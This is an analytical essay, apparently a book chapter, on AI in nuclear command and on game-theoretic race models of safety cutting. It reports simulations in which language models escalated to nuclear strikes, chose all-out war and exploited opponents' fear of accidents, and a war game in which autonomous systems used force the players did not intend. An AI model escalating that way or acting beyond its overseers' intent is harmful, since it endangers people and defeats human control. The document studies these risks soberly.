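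In a more detailed test, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne assigned each option a number that the models did not see. Conventional war went up to 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. At the nuclear levels there was also a 5 to 15 per cent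 chance that an accident would push an action up one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident would know.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
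| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, and Payne reports this as nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because two of the options above 450 are only threats to attack cities. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice. In his main account, Payne attributes both cases solely to accidents, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choices.

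No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models did sometimes reduce the violence, and they chose to return all forces to their starting positions 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their moves. Nazir and Imtiaz therefore overstate the result when they write that no model chose de-escalation under acute pressure. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

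GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median score of its highest action per game was 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. In one game with a deadline, it had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected it to stay with conventional weapons. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and an accident turned this into all-out war.

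An official who had tried GPT-5.2 only in exercises without time pressure would have judged it a cautious adviser. But a leader considering launch on warning has very little time to decide, so such exercises could be a poor guide to the advice that leader would get.

The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. The side that chose the higher option generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent finished preparing. In other scenarios, they were told that a leader who backed down would lose allies or power. The games with the highest stakes also had deadlines, so the time limit may not explain all of the change in GPT-5.2. Payne acknowledges this and warns that 21 games are too few for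 firm statistical conclusions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Each model's behaviour in Payne's games also seems to depend on the game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short dilemmas, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts about subjects such as limits on autonomous weapons. On average, the models failed to choose the action that was best for the two sides combined in 39 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 13 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 67 per cent for one of the Qwen models. Gemini 3 Flash, the most erratic player in the nuclear games, made the cooperative choice in 85 per cent of stag hunts but only 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 31 per cent of stag hunts and 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Another language model wrote the dilemmas, so they may not resemble real ones closely, but the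 results are a good reason not to call any model a hawk or a dove on the basis of one game.

Payne had no human players for comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models simulating such teams in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts showed considerable overall agreement, though the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. A planner therefore could not rely on such a model to show how a particular rival leader would react.

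No state is known to have put a general-purpose language model in command of nuclear forces. A more realistic concern is how leaders would use its advice. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that if a pre-emptive strike comes out best in six simulations out of ten, planners will remember that number in a real crisis. They offer no evidence that this has happened, but Payne's results show that such a number could mislead. Anyone who saw the win rates without the scoring rules might conclude that escalation is a winning strategy.

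### Two systems that react to each other

Each state can review its own software carefully and still miss a danger that arises only when that software interacts with a rival's. This happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' reconstruction, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

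Some economists dispute how much that one seller mattered. But the crash could happen without any program malfunctioning, and no firm could have tested all the programs together because they belonged to competitors.

Military alert systems could behave similarly. Suppose that whenever State B raises its readiness, State A's system raises A's by a times as much, and B's system then raises B's by b times A's increase. Each full exchange multiplies the change by a·b. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.6, the product is 0.9, and the effect of a false reading gradually dies out. If B raises b to 0.7, the product is 1.05, and after 50 exchanges the change is more than 11 times its original size.

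Neither state can work out the product alone, since each keeps its own number secret. But one cautious state can stabilise both, because A's strong reactions do no lasting harm as long as b stays below two thirds. The speed of the exchanges determines whether anyone has time to intervene. If officials on each side meet before responding and an exchange takes a day, 50 exchanges take seven weeks. Programs that need a minute for each exchange would finish all 50 in less than an hour.

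A military spiral should be slower than the crash because officers normally approve changes in nuclear alert, whereas the trading programs could buy and sell without approval. Bombers and submarines also take hours to move, and a rival may take longer still to notice. But a spiral would be harder to stop. The exchange could halt trading for everyone, and the markets later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas no authority can pause two hostile states or undo a strike. The comparison fits best where programs already act without approval, as in some missile and cyber defence.

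*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea had autonomous weapons. Players tried to show resolve by giving their systems more autonomy. At one point, systems in autonomous mode responded with force to a situation that the players had not foreseen and did not want to meet with force. The report also argues that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

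This was a single game about conventional forces, and people decided how the imaginary machines would behave, so it provides no estimate of how likely such an escalation is. But the players chose to hand over control during a crisis, when an error is most dangerous.

In Payne's games, accidents occurred in 86 per cent of matches, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate moves. The models could have explained publicly that an escalation was unintended, but some exploited the fear it had caused, as a human leader might.

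Errors can also spread between a single state's systems. Shanahan warns that a minor mistake in one model can have much larger effects once other models use its output. He adds that no existing simulation can capture all of nuclear command, control and communications during a real crisis. Testing each program separately would therefore miss some of the danger.

### When people are the weaker part

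People sometimes reject correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of people under extreme stress replacing a correct output with their own mistaken judgement. Critics also blamed the displays, which did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a better display might have helped the crew.

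Automated systems can also react to each other safely. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that coordinate their instructions, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, over the German town of Überlingen, the crew of a Russian airliner followed a controller's order to descend instead of their system's instruction to climb. They hit a cargo plane that was descending as its own system had instructed, and 71 people died. The two systems had produced a safe solution because engineers had built them to a common standard and both crews wanted to avoid a collision, but rival warning systems have no such standard.

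Medicine provides good evidence that experts can do better with an AI aid than without one. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than ordinary screening, with much less work for the radiologists. The researchers could measure the improvement in detection because further tests showed who had cancer.

Developers of warning software can get similar feedback on some tasks. They can compare a new signal with real examples from missile tests and space launches, and engineers can find out whether a sensor was faulty. The uses Agahi describes, such as ruling out false missile tracks, are mostly tasks of this kind. In targeting, experts quoted by The Decoder suggest that software could compare a military database with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to check. In Minab, that might have given the reviewers the independent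 source they lacked.

But Agahi also notes that software may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Engineers can test whether a program recognises sunlight on clouds or a broken sensor, but they have no confirmed nuclear missile attack to use in testing whether it recognises a rival's decision to start a war.

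## What do race models predict about safety?

Testing warning software and reviewing its output take time, so a state that fears being slower than its rival may do less of each. Games in which states choose only whether to arm cannot show how much less. In race models, each competitor sets its own level of safety, so these models show how far competition would lower it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that many later ones extend or dispute. The model describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the paper suggests using it for other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

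### A race that rewards cutting corners

Each team in the model has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and deploys its technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

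A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team gains at most one point in the race by dropping all its precautions, which makes up for any lack of skill if μ is 0.5 but is rarely enough if μ is 10.

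Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since researchers may know their budget without knowing how hard the problem is. All n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and an equally careful rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut gains it ε·se/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

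s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The same limit applies to the other formulas below.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. With two teams, the stronger one wins, so a team's chance of winning is x/μ. A cut of ε lets it overtake some rivals that are slightly stronger. Those rivals are also slightly more careful, because safety rises with capability at some rate s′, so an extra point of capability raises a rival's score by only 1 − s′. The cut therefore raises the chance of winning by ε/[(1 − s′)μ], and each extra win is again worth se. The cost is εx/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives se = x(1 − s′), which has the solution s = x/(e + 1). For n teams, the formula is

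s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they would rarely win anyway and so have little to lose by cutting them. People may behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two strongest teams. When the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader as long as s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), which means as long as s is more than Δ/e. To keep its lead, the leader lowers its safety to

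s = Δ/e

For example, suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the runner-up can win with a safety just under 0.4. Its payoff is then also just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if the leader wins. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up has to go below 0.2 to win, but it already gets 0.2 by losing, so it has no reason to undercut the leader.

### What knowledge does to the risk

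The table gives the chance of a disaster in each case.

| Teams | Enmity e | Skill range μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 1.5, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety of 0.75. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety of half that capability, so only the strongest possible team still chooses 0.75. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5. When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1. The lead also averages 0.5, but the cap makes average safety slightly lower.

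With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Under public knowledge, the leader takes every precaution when its lead is at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Under private knowledge, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of 0.67.

Public knowledge is much riskier than private knowledge when skill matters more. If e is 1 and μ is 4, the risk for two teams is zero with no information, 8 per cent with private knowledge and 23 per cent with public knowledge. With private knowledge, a disaster can occur only if both teams are weak, which is fairly unlikely, but with public knowledge two strong teams also cut their precautions if they find that they are close in skill.

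Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information can be a hazard, because teams that know nothing are always the safest. More rivals usually increase the danger. When teams have no information, each is less likely to win against more competitors, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. With public knowledge, the top two of five teams are usually closer in skill than two teams competing alone. The exception is when knowledge is private and skill matters a lot. If e is 0.5 and μ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the best of five is less likely to be weak.

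### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the better performer lose sometimes. Two states compete, and each one's performance k is its capability minus its safety. The chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

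where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which determines how much a small lead matters. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness also determines how much safety two equally capable states will give up if each knows the other's strength. At even odds, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. The expected gain is therefore se·mε/4 and the expected loss is ε/2, so each state chooses s = 2/(me), or total safety if 2/(me) is more than 1.

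| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two equal states (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 |

States that know they are far apart in capability compete much less. With m at 5, e at 1 and a capability gap of 1, the formulas give a safety of 0.98 for the leader and 0.25 for the other state. The leader wins about 80 per cent of the time. The chance of a disaster is 17 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for two equal states.

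Public knowledge therefore calms states that discover a wide gap and alarms those that discover a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. When m falls, equal states soon become more careful, because cutting corners gains each of them less. With private knowledge, a weak state still cuts its precautions, because its rival may be weak too and because luck now gives it some chance of beating a strong one.

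In their main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two when m passes about 6. At that point a lead of 0.1 wins only 65 per cent of the time, so this can happen even when the outcome of the race is far from certain. But the difference in risk can be very small. With the same μ and e and unlimited decisiveness, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5 per cent for either kind of knowledge.

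This changes the earlier advice to a state that already knows its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought secrecy about capabilities might help when enmity is high, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can be safer even then, if luck matters enough. States with no information are still at least as safe as states with private knowledge.

The first atomic bomb illustrates the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it spent far more to speed it up.

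Their examples of how information affects a race are less convincing. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. The model could explain the difference, but so could the fact that South Africa had no rival of similar strength trying to build the same weapons.

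### A posture has no finish line

Applying these models to strategic command means finding a counterpart for each of their terms.

| In the race models | In strategic command |
|---|---|
| Capability | Good sensors, communications and forces that can survive an attack |
| Safety | The safety margin |
| Winning | Acting before an enemy can prevent it |
| Disaster | A launch on a false warning |
| Enmity | The harm of acting too late, as a share of the harm of a mistaken nuclear war |
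| Decisiveness | How much a small lead in time changes the outcome |

Winning is the part of race models that fits nuclear command least well. An article in Lawfare argues that military AI development has no finish line, because states keep adding dangerous capabilities indefinitely. A state also gains nothing from a faster launch process unless it is attacked. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the motive for automating as fear. A state that expects a disarming attack might automate its launch process further, put its forces on higher alert or give field commanders more authority in advance.

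Another difference is that disaster in the race models can happen only once, when the winner deploys its technology, while a state that shortens its checks takes the added risk every day. If the shorter checks add a one in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch each day, the added chance of at least one such launch is 3.6 per cent over a year and 31 per cent over ten. A government thinking only about today's crisis could easily accept a daily risk that it would reject if it considered the whole decade.

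*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger that the older models combine. State hazard comes from having a system in use and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from each advance to a system whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan models AI companies, but a command system has both hazards too. A government that stops upgrading its warning software avoids the danger of new versions but still faces the daily risk of running the current one.

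New versions may be especially dangerous at first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites Geist and Lohn's view that errors are most likely in a "break-in period" just after AI makes something new possible, such as decision support about escalation. Security competition can push states to deploy a system before that period is over. If the Pentagon's rule on fielding new models within 30 days applied to nuclear warning, a warning system might rarely get past its break-in period.

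A false belief that a race is under way can also be enough to erode safety. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. This is consistent with the race models, in which a state's choice depends on the competition it believes it faces.

### Decisiveness and enmity

The conclusion about decisiveness applies best here because it doesn't require the race to have a finish line. A state cuts its safety checks only if the time saved is likely to change the outcome. For a country with submarines that can retaliate days later, a minute's lead changes very little, so m is close to zero and the model predicts full precautions. For a ship's crew with a missile 90 seconds away, m is high. A state with vulnerable forces falls in between, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk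 of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

The risk a government accepts depends on how decisive its leaders believe a lead in AI would be. A commander who tells his government that a small lead would be decisive encourages it to accept more risk, whether or not he is right.

Enmity also has a clear counterpart in command, though its value is probably far below 1. A value of 1 would mean that acting too late is as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That might be true for a government that expected to be destroyed, but not for one that expected only to lose a crisis over an island. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem in its own model, in which defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

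*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the decision to race depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with defeat. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and a winner that raced causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time. The difference between defeat and victory counts as one unit. For two equal states in a fairly decisive, winner-takes-all race, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a disaster is less than 1.6 units worse than defeat, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 units worse. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.

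Armstrong and colleagues' model already treats a disaster as worse than defeat whenever enmity is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues present allowing for a much worse disaster as a departure from it. Roussel and colleagues' two thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10 in the older model. A government that thought a mistaken nuclear war at least ten times as bad as losing a crisis would therefore pause.

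Low enmity does not guarantee safety. With e at 0.1, μ at 1 and two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues still give a risk of 39 per cent with private knowledge, compared with 10 per cent with public knowledge and zero with none. The teams' scores are then so close together that a small cut in precautions puts a team ahead of many possible rivals. This result assumes that the highest score always wins, which requires m to be unlimited. If m were 10, both teams would take every precaution, so low enmity can reduce risk much more when luck plays a small part in who wins.

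Lower enmity makes a race safer but may not always make one less likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if defeat is less terrible than catastrophe, breaking an agreement could become more tempting in some cases, because losing the race that follows would be less frightening.

### When both sides' mistakes count

The basic models count only the winner's safety, but in strategic command the slower state's warning system can also start a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly address this with an extension in which the chance of avoiding a disaster is a weighted average of both states' safety levels. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because some of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival.

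The effect can be large. For two states with no information, unlimited decisiveness, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the risk is 25 per cent if only the winner's safety counts. If both states' safety counts equally, each state lowers its safety from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk rises to 62.5 per cent.

Averaging the two states' safety levels doesn't quite fit nuclear command, because one false launch is enough to cause a disaster. If avoiding disaster requires both systems to work, their safety levels must be multiplied. With the same values, each state then keeps its safety at 0.75, but the risk of disaster is still 44 per cent (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). The danger is greater than in the basic model either way, but how much greater depends on how the two sides' errors combine.

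### What a repeated choice changes

Applying the race models' results about information to command systems takes more assumptions. In the models, states may or may not know each other's capabilities. In command systems, the most important secret is the safety level, which a rival can't easily see. Governments also don't know how well their own systems would work in a nuclear war, because nobody has fought one with them. That may put states closer to the models' no-information case, which is the safest, but only if they admit how little they know.

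Secrecy can also be more harmful when states can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, and pausing development doesn't end the risk until safety knowledge catches up. This model resembles a standing military posture more closely than a model of a race with one deployment does.

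The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. In one example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, while safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to the safe speed permanently. If it is above 1, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, although both firms would prefer restraint.

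At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races. Slowing down alone is therefore a mistake, although it reduces the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 per cent.

Restraint is harder to maintain when a firm's progress stays hidden for a time. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if progress is detected soon enough, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival responds. Restraint depends on detection in the same way in Balsgaard's model of a repeated arms race. Secrecy about automation is therefore a problem for states that want to hold back together, even though ignorance looks helpful in the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues.

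Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop permanently but suspect that a rival may never stop. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

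Neither paper models nuclear command. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pause their progress but cannot undo it, whereas a state can lower its risk almost immediately by putting officers back into the decision chain. The firms also earn profits every day, while a faster launch process gives a state little daily benefit, except perhaps in deterring an attack. Both differences should make restraint easier for states, provided each can tell that the other is holding back.

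The effect of adding rivals depends on whether they compete for the same thing. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but not every pair competes. Britain and France, for example, do not shorten their safety checks to beat each other. A new nuclear state adds another source of accidents wherever it is, but it puts competitive pressure mainly on the states that fear it will attack them.

It is also uncertain whether greater danger would deter states from racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger does deter racing, because the firms have continuing profits to protect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the opposite for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that race, a more harmful catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a technology even though they expect to lose by doing so. Strategic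 command normally offers no such prize, but it would if a state believed a fast enough first strike could disarm its rival completely.

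## Do all states end up with the margin of the least careful one?

The boldest claim about AI in strategic command is that competition reduces every state's safety margin to that of the state that has cut its checks furthest. Two more modest claims sound similar, and evidence for either can easily be mistaken for evidence of the bold one.

### Convergence, the weakest link and the close rival

The bold claim is that states converge, each cutting its safety margin until it is as thin as the thinnest. The weakest-link claim is that the least careful state creates most of the shared danger, even if nobody follows its example. The close-rival claim is that a leading state's margin depends on how near its closest competitor is. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, a leader whose lead is public chooses a safety level equal to that lead divided by the level of enmity, so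 a leader that is far enough ahead stays careful.

The claim that the least careful state sets the risk for everyone follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful state has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a nuclear war by accident, and a less careful one has a 2 per cent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or about 2.1 per cent.

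| Careful state | Less careful state | Together, in one year | Together, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0% | 2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 2% (it matches) | 2% | 4.0% | 33% |

The total risk would nearly double if the careful state became as careless as its rival. A leader could miss this and conclude that care is pointless, because most of the danger comes from abroad and the total would hardly fall even if the careful state removed its own risk completely.

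A careful state may also be able to contain a rival's mistake, for example by checking whether a single missile was fired in error before responding. If it could stop half of the rival's accidents from leading to war, the total would be 1.1 per cent. If it matched the rival, it would lose that ability as well, and the total would rise to 4.0 per cent.

### The case for convergence

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a formal version of the convergence claim. Most of their paper is about work and the cost of checking what AI produces, but a short section deals with rival powers. It defines a power's security as

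own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. Effort spent on alignment slows the growth of capability, so a power that pauses to improve alignment loses security if its rival races on. Catalini and colleagues conclude that both powers cut alignment to a "minimum viable floor", although both would be better off with more of it. They argue that powers behave this way because the danger of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future.

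The conclusion depends on the formula leaving out the possibility of disaster. Without that risk, alignment has only a downside, so any power would cut it as far as possible. The rivalry coefficient, ψ, doesn't affect this choice, because a power's own alignment effort doesn't change its rival's capability. Even when ψ is zero, meaning a power doesn't care about its rival at all, its best choice is the minimum. Both powers therefore end up at the same level without responding to each other.

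A better reason to expect convergence comes from *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post written partly with Nuño Sempere. It considers two competitors who can each shift effort from safety to speed, in a race where a small lead does not guarantee victory. In the terms of the earlier race models, a competitor gains from a small shift only if

(% fall in own safety) / (% rise in chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e) × (rival's safety / own safety)

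If both are equally careful, the right-hand side equals enmity, e. A cut that lowers safety by 2 per cent and raises the chance of winning by 4 per cent gives a ratio of 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if e is above about 0.5.

A careful competitor becomes more willing to cut corners when its rival is reckless, because a victory for the reckless side would probably end in disaster anyway. With enmity at 0.3, a competitor whose safety level is 0.9 will accept ratios up to 0.3 against an equally careful rival, but up to 0.53 against one whose safety level is only 0.6. For the reckless side, the limit is slightly below zero, so no cut is worth making. It would do better to add precautions, because it has less to fear from a careful winner than from its own technology. The two safety levels therefore move towards each other, and the lower one doesn't simply set the standard.

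### A disaster also hits the state that cut corners

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that rivals would settle at a very low level of safety. In *AI races*, an unpublished article about companies, he argues that a company that cuts safety work to get ahead may cause a disaster that ruins it too, and that all sides have better options than racing with minimal safety. For instance, they could choose at random who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the problem, such as publishing safety research. The article's public abstract is AI-generated, so it is a reliable guide only to the outline of the argument.

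Rivals could gain a lot by agreeing that one of them will drop out of the race. Suppose two equal rivals have cut their safety to 0.1, so that a victory by either has a one in ten chance of being safe, and each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, the race is worth 0.05 to each, because each has an even chance of winning. If they instead tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the winner could take every precaution, and the toss would be worth 0.5 to each, ten times as much.

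But rivals may fail to reach an outcome that both prefer, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here the loser would have to honour the toss. Ord's starting point is the part that applies best to strategic command. A state that launched nuclear weapons by mistake would probably suffer retaliation within the hour, so it has a selfish reason to avoid its own errors, however careless its rival is.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a rival's selfish fear of disaster can also make it safer for a firm to pause alone, which makes restraint easier to sustain from the start. But if the danger is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

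The history of biological weapons offers some support. *Information Hazards in AI Races* reports the argument that states have rarely used these weapons, despite a weak treaty against them, because they can so easily infect the user. The risk of infecting themselves did less to stop states from preparing such weapons. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 and did not resume it, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the treaty in 1972, and pathogens escaped from its laboratories more than once. The two countries' safety margins therefore moved apart, and the less careful country created most of the danger.

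### When a state gains by pausing

Roussel and colleagues' model of a race to superintelligence specifies when restraint serves a state's own interest. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, a safe loser gets nothing. A state that pauses is completely safe but less likely to win, while winning by racing carries the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe mentioned earlier.

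The decision depends on C and on q, the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. In a winner-takes-all race with fairly little luck (W = 1 and the paper's uncertainty setting at 0.1), the formulas imply that a state will pause if C is above 5.18q − 1 when its rival pauses, or above 19.73q − 1 when its rival races. The first row of the table repeats the earlier thresholds for equal states, and the other rows show how they change when one state is stronger.

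| Stronger state's chance of winning | Both race | Only the weaker state races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

In the last row, the states' safety margins can diverge and stay apart. The stronger state will probably win anyway, so it prefers to avoid a catastrophe, while the weaker one gambles on a small chance of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It is consistent with the weakest-link claim but contradicts the claim that margins converge.

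States can pause more easily when luck plays a larger role. If the uncertainty setting doubles to 0.2, two equal states both pause whenever C is above about 2.2, compared with 8.9 before. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes a related, non-mathematical argument that people who think racing serves a country's interests underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

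A state acts on its estimate of C, which may be far from the true value. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates are rising, and they point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government's estimate is high enough to make it pause. The paper is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and the states in its model decide only once.

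### When a shared disaster deters nobody

In David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, rational players deploy a technology even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose the technology is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deployment costs 10 and is safe 80 per cent of the time. Each side loses 1,000 in a disaster.

The side that deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, or −130. The side that lets its rival go first has an expected payoff of −200, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Each side hurries to deploy because −130 is better than −200. The expected harm of 200 is in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the harm from a disaster were 5,000 instead, the payoffs would be −930 and −1,000, and each side would still deploy.

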